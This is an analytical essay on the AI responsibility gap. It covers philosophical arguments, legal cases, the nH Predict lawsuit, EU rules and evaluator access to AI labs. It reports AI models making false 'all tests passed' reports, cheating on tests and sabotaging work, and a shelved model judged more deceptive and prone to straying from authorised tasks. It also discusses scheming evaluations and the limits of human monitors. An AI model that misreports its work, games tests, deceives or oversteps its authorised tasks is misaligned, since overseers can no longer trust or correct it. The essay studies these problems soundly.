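Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 and can partly read its internal states, but still can't be sure what the model has learned about sandboxes. A company that only pays to use a model knows far less. If nobody knows what an AI system has learned until it does harm, it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible for that harm. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this problem its name.

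### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary products. You are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle in the normal way, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Likewise, an operating manual gives you control over a device by describing what it will do, and responsibility comes with that control.

This division is hard to apply to machines that learn in use. The lifts in an office tower may adapt to their passengers by trial and error, for example by waiting at a floor where a conference is taking place. Suppose they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour and she misses an important meeting. She used the lift normally and the manufacturer built it well, but the system has since changed its own settings in response to passengers the manufacturer knew nothing about. The delay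 need not be a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

The general argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that have changed since it left the factory, so its makers and users can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
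3. Often they can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
4. Without prediction or supervision, they don't have enough control.

It follows that nobody is responsible when such a machine does harm. Matthias rejects the solution of having a human expert check everything the machine does. He considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he argues, nobody would need the program. He also thinks people will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

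In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates one at a time. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less they determine its choices. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. He thinks it also becomes less fair to hold the officer who sent the aircraft responsible as the aircraft makes more of its own choices. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, but a shell doesn't choose its target. That leaves the aircraft, which nobody can punish because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it,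 so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Giving a person the final decision may not solve the problem. Sparrow describes research on displays that show fighter pilots icons of other aircraft, already sorted by a computer into friends and enemies. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer to sort the aircraft correctly. The programmer was in a similar position when she released her program on the strength of the coding assistant's report that the tests had passed.

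Matthias's argument does not fit the assistant perfectly. The assistant's weights did not change after its release, so any tendency to make false reports was probably there when the developer could still test for it. Stored notes may change what the assistant does later, but this failure did not depend on them.

Another problem with the argument is that people can foresee a kind of error without being able to predict each instance of it. Nobody could have predicted that this particular report would be false, but Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public coding sessions it examined, so people can foresee that some reports will be. Matthias dismisses such statistics. He writes that even knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors and doesn't help us decide who is responsible.

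Suppose 2% of an assistant's test reports are false, and a company accepts 500 of them without checking. It should expect about ten to be false. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 500 reports are true is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. So the company had reason to expect some false reports, even if it didn't know which ones they were.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. All four could arise with a coding assistant.

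| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | The developer, the programmer and her employer each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | The programmer can tell customers only that the assistant said the program worked |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare office uses the program, and the private supplier won't reveal how it works |
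| Active responsibility | People who know that they ought to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The developer's engineers think that checking reports is the user's job |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean a duty to explain oneself, which is closer to Shoemaker's "answerability" than to his "accountability."

These gaps can arise even if a machine never learns anything. A self-driving car may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and bureaucracies had it long before AI. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, distinguishes it from a true responsibility gap. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, one crew member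 had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had failed to check them. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each had.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better records could show who did what and let the programmer explain her decision to her customers, but they would not make someone with a good excuse culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about gaps in culpability partly because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, and because victims may go uncompensated. For a system that developers can retrain, the gap in active responsibility may matter even more, because if nobody thinks it is their job to look for false reports, the next version is likely to make them too.

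### Is anyone responsible after all?

The answer depends partly on what makes a person responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps to this question. Some philosophers think facts about a person, such as how much control they had, determine whether others may hold them responsible. Others follow Strawson and think the practice of holding people responsible comes first. Oimann and Tollon found no author who took the second view and believed in a responsibility gap.

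In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates such a gap. He thinks we can hold AI systems to account by imposing sanctions on them, correcting bad patterns of behaviour and seeing that they improve. In the coding assistant's case, the developer could correct the assistant. But a trainer can correct a dog that bites without anyone concluding that the dog was responsible. The customers would still need someone to explain what went wrong and make up their losses, and the assistant can't pay them. Tigard's proposal might prevent another false report, but it doesn't change who is responsible for this one.

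#### Choosing to take the risk

People can be responsible for what happens after they lose control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. On this view, someone who uses an unpredictable machine is likewise responsible for the harm it causes if that kind of harm was foreseeable.

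Sparrow and the chapter draw opposite conclusions about an officer who sends a child soldier into battle. Sparrow thinks that child soldiers make enough of their own decisions to weaken the officer's responsibility, but understand too little to be responsible themselves. The chapter predicts that most people would hold the officer responsible if the child killed civilians. That seems right, because an officer who gives a child a gun has done something terrible even before the child fires it, and the child's immaturity makes it worse. It would similarly be strange if a machine's lack of moral understanding excused the people who chose to rely on it.

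The chapter is less convincing when it names the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible. That may be true of a commander who deploys a weapon, but the coding assistant's developer can test thousands of sessions and change the training, while the programmer may see only a short message. If the developer told her that 2% of reports were false, she took a known risk by not checking, but if it advertised an assistant that tests its own work, the developer accepted most of the risk on her behalf.

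The chapter also concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. A possible example is the study in which a model learned to cheat on programming tests and then tried to sabotage other work. A developer whose model did this before anyone had reported such behaviour might have had a good excuse, but a developer who trains a model on the same kind of faulty tests today has a much weaker one. Such a gap therefore tends to close once someone publishes what happened in the first case and others learn from it.

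Some philosophers doubt that a remaining responsibility gap would be so bad. The chapter argues that programmers can prevent a repeat by repairing the system, whether or not anyone deserves punishment, and that a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth even when there is no culprit. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that people should welcome some gaps, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. But deciding whether to run the tests was not a tragic choice. Repairing the assistant would help its future users, but not the customers the faulty program had already harmed.

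#### The problem as a lack of control

Like Tigard, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps, but for a different reason. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that when someone is at fault, the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that a machine may pose a greater risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap. In *Artificial agents* (2024), they describe this gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate.

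This describes the coding assistant well. It can change a program that thousands of people use, but nothing in a basic loop makes its reports depend on whether it ran the tests. Even before anyone settles who deserves blame, the developer could narrow the control gap by having the surrounding program attach the real test results to every report.

But someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare autonomous machines to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took proper care, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, whereas people still dispute what it means for AI. This fair reply also applies to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp. They show what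 needs fixing and propose a "duty of moral control", but a duty needs someone to carry it out, and they leave open who should answer if nobody does.

#### Too many people to ask

There may be too many responsible people rather than too few. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that you are answerable for a harm if you helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if you did nothing wrong. He draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he would wrong the parents if he told them the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when you fail to act on it. If you should take your children to the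 beach today but can't, you still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow.

On Kiener's view, many people are answerable for an accident that involves AI. In one of his examples, Carol has written software that sometimes makes a self-driving car speed up during a brief gap in the fog. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too. In the coding assistant's case, the engineers who trained it, the evaluators who preferred its cheerful reports, the programmer and her manager might all be answerable.

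Customers can't question everyone, and Kiener thinks that picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. As he puts it, "we cannot use what we have". But he overstates the problem with picking out a few. He allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. It isn't arbitrary, then, to start with the developer that chose the training method, and to leave until last an evaluator who compared a few pairs of answers without seeing the record.

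Critics may say that answering for something without being at fault isn't real moral responsibility, and that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that once people have a fair system for demanding answers, they may no longer need blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. This is plausible for the parents in his example, but customers who have lost money need more than an explanation, and being answerable in Kiener's sense doesn't by itself oblige anyone to pay. His account removes much of the gap in answerability, but people still need to decide who pays for the loss.

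### Can someone take responsibility on?

If nobody is clearly answerable already, perhaps someone can agree to be. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), a reply to Sparrow, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal link to its actions. In the coding assistant's case, a senior executive at the developer might agree before its release to take the blame for its false reports. The executive would then have a strong reason to ask how often it makes them. If nobody who knew the answer would take the blame, that would be a good reason not to release the assistant.

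Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch think people can also take responsibility afterwards. On Enoch's view, the lorry driver isn't responsible immediately after the accident, but he can make himself responsible by an act of will, and he ought to. Kiener extended the idea to people in suitable positions who declare themselves responsible for harm done by AI. The main objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener now replies that many people were already answerable, and that the one who steps forward allows the others to question him without treating him unfairly.

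Relationships might also give someone a reason to take responsibility. In 2025 the philosophers Niël Conradie and Saskia Nagel made an argument based on relationships and trustworthiness. Such an argument can begin with Karen Jones's point that trustworthy people respond to being counted on. A company that invites customers to depend on its software, then disowns what the software does, isn't responding to their dependence. If it wants to be worthy of their trust, it has a reason to answer for harm it couldn't have prevented. This explains better than a bare declaration why the company, rather than a generous stranger, should take responsibility. It works less well for people who have no dealings with the company, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

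These proposals are persuasive about duties to explain, repair and pay, but not about blame. People can take on those duties simply by agreeing to them, as an insurance company does when it sells a policy. But an insurer that agrees to pay for a fire isn't to blame for the fire, and an executive who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a model does isn't thereby to blame for a lie it later produces. Blame depends on what the executive did, knew or cared about. It can still become appropriate if the executive agreed to watch for false reports and then never looked.

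### The moral crumple zone

Assigning responsibility also carries a risk, because a company could name a junior employee as responsible for its AI system and then make that employee take the blame when something goes wrong. Sparrow described a version of this problem in 2007. An army could always decide that the commanding officer will answer for a robot's crimes, but the officer might then be punished for something no officer could control.

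The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because of an indicator on the control panel, but the indicator showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many people nevertheless blamed the operators.

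The sentence "all tests passed" misled the programmer in much the same way. If her contract made her responsible for everything the assistant produced, her employer could say she should have checked. In experiments, people often blamed a human user less when a machine had helped cause the harm, so the public might sympathise with her. But that wouldn't help her much if her employer decided whether to dismiss her.

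Elish's objection defeats some assignments of responsibility, but not all. A ship's captain answers for the ship, and people don't consider captains scapegoats just for accepting that role, because a captain normally has the means to keep the ship safe.

### What a fair assignment requires

Wallace's standard, that it is unfair to hold someone to a demand that they can't understand or meet, helps to show what those means are. Suppose the programmer's employer wants to make her answerable for the test reports that her team's coding assistants produce. The assignment is fair only if at least four things are true:

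- She knows what kinds of false report the assistants make, and can see whether they ran the tests.
- She has enough time to check.
- She has the authority to stop a release or switch off an assistant.
- She can refuse the role without serious harm to herself.

The first three follow from the traditional conditions of knowledge and control. Without the record of commands, she would see only the messages that misled her before. She also needs authority, because otherwise she could find a fault and be unable to stop a manager from releasing the program. Even formal authority isn't always enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

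Suppose the assistants produce 60 reports a day, each takes ten minutes to check, and her manager gives her two hours for the job. She has time to check only 12 reports, or one in five. If 2% of reports are false, there will be 1.2 false ones on an average day. If she chooses which to check at random and never makes a mistake, an average of 0.96 false reports a day will still reach the customers. It would be unfair to blame her for those, but fair to blame her if she approved one of the twelve without looking at it.

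The freedom to refuse has a different basis, which is consent. Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque binds the person who signs it because they chose to sign, and a signature means little if the alternative was losing their job. Not every duty depends on consent. Drivers have to take care on the road even if they can't earn a living without driving. The freedom to refuse therefore matters most when a role exposes someone to liability for harm they could not have prevented. An employer may reasonably require a programmer to check reports carefully, but it shouldn't require her to answer personally for those she had no time to check.

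When one of these conditions fails, someone is still responsible, usually whoever withheld what the checker needed. The manager who allowed two hours chose to let four-fifths of the reports go unchecked, and can fairly be asked why. If the developer hid the record of commands, the developer can fairly be asked why.

By these conditions, the developer is usually the fairest party to hold answerable first. It has the most evidence about the model, decides when to release it and can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Competition puts pressure on the developer, but it is much freer to refuse than most employees are. However, it may not know that a hospital is using its coding assistant to write software for drug pumps. The hospital does know, and should answer for choosing the assistant for that work and for how carefully it checked the results.

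### "The AI did it" as a legal defence

Courts and legislatures usually have to decide who pays, which is a narrower question than who deserves blame. Under two recent legal developments, a company cannot shift responsibility for paying to a machine it uses.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia considered wrong information that the airline's chatbot had given a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument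 "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care over the information it gave customers. It didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent, or whether anyone at the company could have predicted the chatbot's answer. The programmer's customers could ask the same question about her employer. But a small claims tribunal made the decision, and it doesn't bind other courts.

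California went further with a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A person or company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the programmer's customers sued in California, neither her employer nor the assistant's developer could escape liability by saying that the assistant had acted on its own.

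But the law doesn't make them automatically liable. Defendants may still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. So a developer who can't use "the AI did it" as a defence could still make a version of Matthias's argument in court, by saying that no reasonable company would have expected the AI to do it. How well that works will depend on what developers already know about their models' failures and whether the people suing can obtain the evidence. An employer could also present evidence that the programmer was at fault, so the statute doesn't by itself prevent a moral crumple zone.

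Even a clear ruling may have little effect on a large company. Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Matthias told *The Irish Times* in 2023 that the gap will not close unless society confronts big technology firms, such as Google and Apple, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

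## Are the people assigned to check an AI system's learning able to do it?

An employer can give a programmer the records, time and authority to check her coding assistant's work, but she may still miss false reports, because people miss mistakes even when they are looking for them. Catching a false report also doesn't show whether the assistant has become less likely to give another.

### Approving, noticing and explaining

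When a company says that people check its AI system, it could mean that they approve or reject single outputs, notice changes in the system's behaviour, or find out why it behaves as it does. Checkers need different evidence for each of these jobs.

To approve an output, a checker needs evidence beyond the system's own account of its work. For a test report, the record of commands is enough. But a checker can do this job very well without the system learning anything. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet many agents that saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat too.

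To notice a change, a checker needs comparable samples from before and after it. Suppose a new version of the assistant gives false reports 4% of the time, and the old version gave them 2% of the time. A standard formula for the number of reports to check from each version is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Here *n* is about 1,140. A programmer who checks 12 reports a day would need 95 working days with each version, and the developer may have replaced both by then. If the rate had jumped from 2% to 20%, 44 reports from each version would be enough, or about four days' work. So a single user can notice a collapse but will probably miss a doubling, which a developer with thousands of sessions could detect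 in a day.

Finding out why a model behaved as it did takes experiments, and usually access to the model's history. Anthropic could investigate Mythos 5 because it could replay sessions with altered evidence, read the model's internal states and retrain an earlier copy. Outsiders sometimes get part of this access. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo tested the model for deception and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, which are copies saved before release. If a fault appears in one checkpoint but not in an earlier one, investigators know roughly which part of training to examine.

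### How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

Doctors trained to use AI may still accept its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and access to ChatGPT's advice. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the doctors who got only sound advice scored 85%. No doctors worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. Still, the training didn't make the doctors immune to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily.

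The effort of objecting also affects how well people check an AI system. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An employer who makes the programmer write up every false report may therefore receive fewer write-ups even if the assistant has not improved.

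Errors may also become harder to catch as they become rarer. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A programmer who has seen fifty correct test reports in a row has a similar reason to stop looking closely, though reading reports isn't the same as searching images.

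Even a careful checker can make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Today's systems are much stronger than those in the experiments, so a human approver probably improves accuracy on fewer tasks now. It may still make sense to keep an approver where her job is also to answer for the decision.

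A checker's mistakes also affect what a system learns. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 summaries of its work, of which 20 are misleading. A reviewer catches 80% of the misleading ones but also rejects 5% of the accurate ones, so she rejects 16 misleading summaries and 49 accurate ones. If the developer trains the system on her rejections, about three quarters of the examples marked bad will be accurate.

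People may also lose the skills that checking requires. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The programming experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned people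 at random, although it measured learning over a single session.

### Does using AI weaken the sense of responsibility?

Checkers need to feel that finding errors is their job, as well as being able to find them. People who delegate to a machine seem to hold themselves to lower standards in at least one respect. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting by setting a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12–16% chose full honesty.

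Setting a goal for the machine let participants profit from a lie without telling it to lie. A manager who instructs a coding assistant to "get everything passing by five o'clock" is in a similar position and may get a false report she never asked for. But the experiment measured dishonesty, which is only indirect evidence of how responsible people felt.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. An AI system's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with the AI, whether it was aggressive or cautious. The attacks were simulated, and cadets may feel differently in real operations. Still, an army can't assume that keeping a person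 in charge ensures that someone takes the decision seriously.

### Who decided when Gene Lokken's care would end?

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit over nH Predict, the algorithm that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses to forecast how long patients will need care.

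In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining two concern the insurance contract. The company had told its customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the question is whether they did.

The two sides describe the review process very differently in their joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). The plaintiffs say the company forces its nurses and doctors to follow nH Predict's forecast exactly. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. A target for the average over many patients would leave more room in any single case, but would still pressure employees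 to offset long stays with short ones.

UnitedHealth Group's fullest reply is in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth. The company says these doctors assess each patient individually and don't rely on nH Predict, which mainly helps staff plan a patient's discharge.

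Both accounts could be partly true. UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although the coordinators make the final choice of date. A patient with a short forecast might therefore be reviewed sooner, and a doctor can end coverage at each review. The forecast could then affect who loses coverage even if no doctor ever looked at it.

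The number of doctors doesn't show how carefully they review. Potter describes a separate case in which the plaintiffs allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at about one a second. To judge whether naviHealth's reviews were real, it would help to know how long doctors spent on each case, how often they approved payment beyond the forecast date, and what happened to staff who did so often. A better test would give different doctors the same patient files with different forecasts. If their denials changed with the forecasts, the doctors would not be deciding independently.

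#### The 90% error rate

The best-known number in the case, the alleged 90% error rate, is weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs base it on their claim that more than 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed, but patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The complaint's figure for how many appeal, about 0.2%, comes from a study of a different kind of health insurance, the plans Americans buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

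Potter reports that in 2023, across all insurers, patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans at issue in the lawsuit, appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. Appeals alone can't narrow this range, but the insurer could do so by having independent doctors review a random sample of the unappealed refusals.

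#### What the court let the plaintiffs see

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March required the company to hand over documents about nH Predict's design and purpose, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It did not require the source code, data or rules behind the forecasts. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether staff deferred to the tool and whether the board noticed problems, but they will find it harder to explain why the tool made a particular forecast for a given patient.

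The order also cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, so the increase doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no settlement, judgment or ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In May, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court postponed an earlier deadline and asked both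 sides to propose later dates for other deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Legal duties to watch what a system learns

The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance to prevent disputes like this. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. A general coding assistant doesn't fall into this category just because it writes code.

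Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help someone compare its behaviour before and after an update.

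These duties cover much of what a fair assignment of responsibility requires. But an organisation could give its overseers training and a stop button and still allow them too little time for each case. None of these articles requires it to measure how many errors its overseers catch, which it could do by planting known errors among the outputs they review.

Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will shape the system's future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Suppose a tool forecasts that each patient will need the average length of past stays, and an insurer stops paying on the forecast day. Three typical patients need 10, 20 and 30 days, so the first forecast is 20. The third patient leaves after 20 days, and the average of the three stays falls to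 16.7. If the tool learns from these stays and the insurer applies each new forecast to three similar patients, the average falls to 14.4, then 13.0. The forecasts eventually approach 10 days, even though the patients' needs never change.

A reviewer who checked each forecast against the patient's actual stay would find the tool more and more accurate, because the forecasts were ending the stays. To detect this, someone would have to compare the forecasts with how long patients needed to stay, or with the stays of patients whose insurer kept paying.

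The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers negotiated a postponement in 2026. Under it, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Matthias's argument that manufacturers can't predict what their products will learn therefore largely fails as a defence against paying compensation. The directive covers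 injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work, so many of the programmer's customers would have to rely on other laws.

Illinois's law SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, to undergo annual independent audits beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit could expose a developer that ignores its own safety procedures, but it is a slow way to notice a change in behaviour because the developer may release several models between audits.

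### Checkers inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have quickly gained much better access to frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, once felt it had to clarify that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything". When METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, the non-public evidence it received consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested companies' most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

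In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

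| Checker | Access | Independence | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to employees' | Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions | They can publish concerns, but Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | They can publish concerns, but OpenAI decides |
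| Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | From inside the company | They would work for the government | The government could block dangerous models |
| OpenAI's own safety staff | From inside the company | They work for OpenAI | They can advise against a release, and OpenAI's leaders can stop it |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change. An evaluator who depends on a company's consent also has some reason not to antagonise it. The right to publish partly makes up for this, since a company that released a model despite an evaluator's public warning would find it hard to claim ignorance later. But if the company asks for a delay and the warning appears after the release, it can't help anyone prevent the release.

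Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would not need the company's consent, but the Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the news site Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The evaluators would also need enough skill and time to use their access.

Wider access also creates a security risk, because a group that can see several companies' secrets is an obvious target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

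### Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

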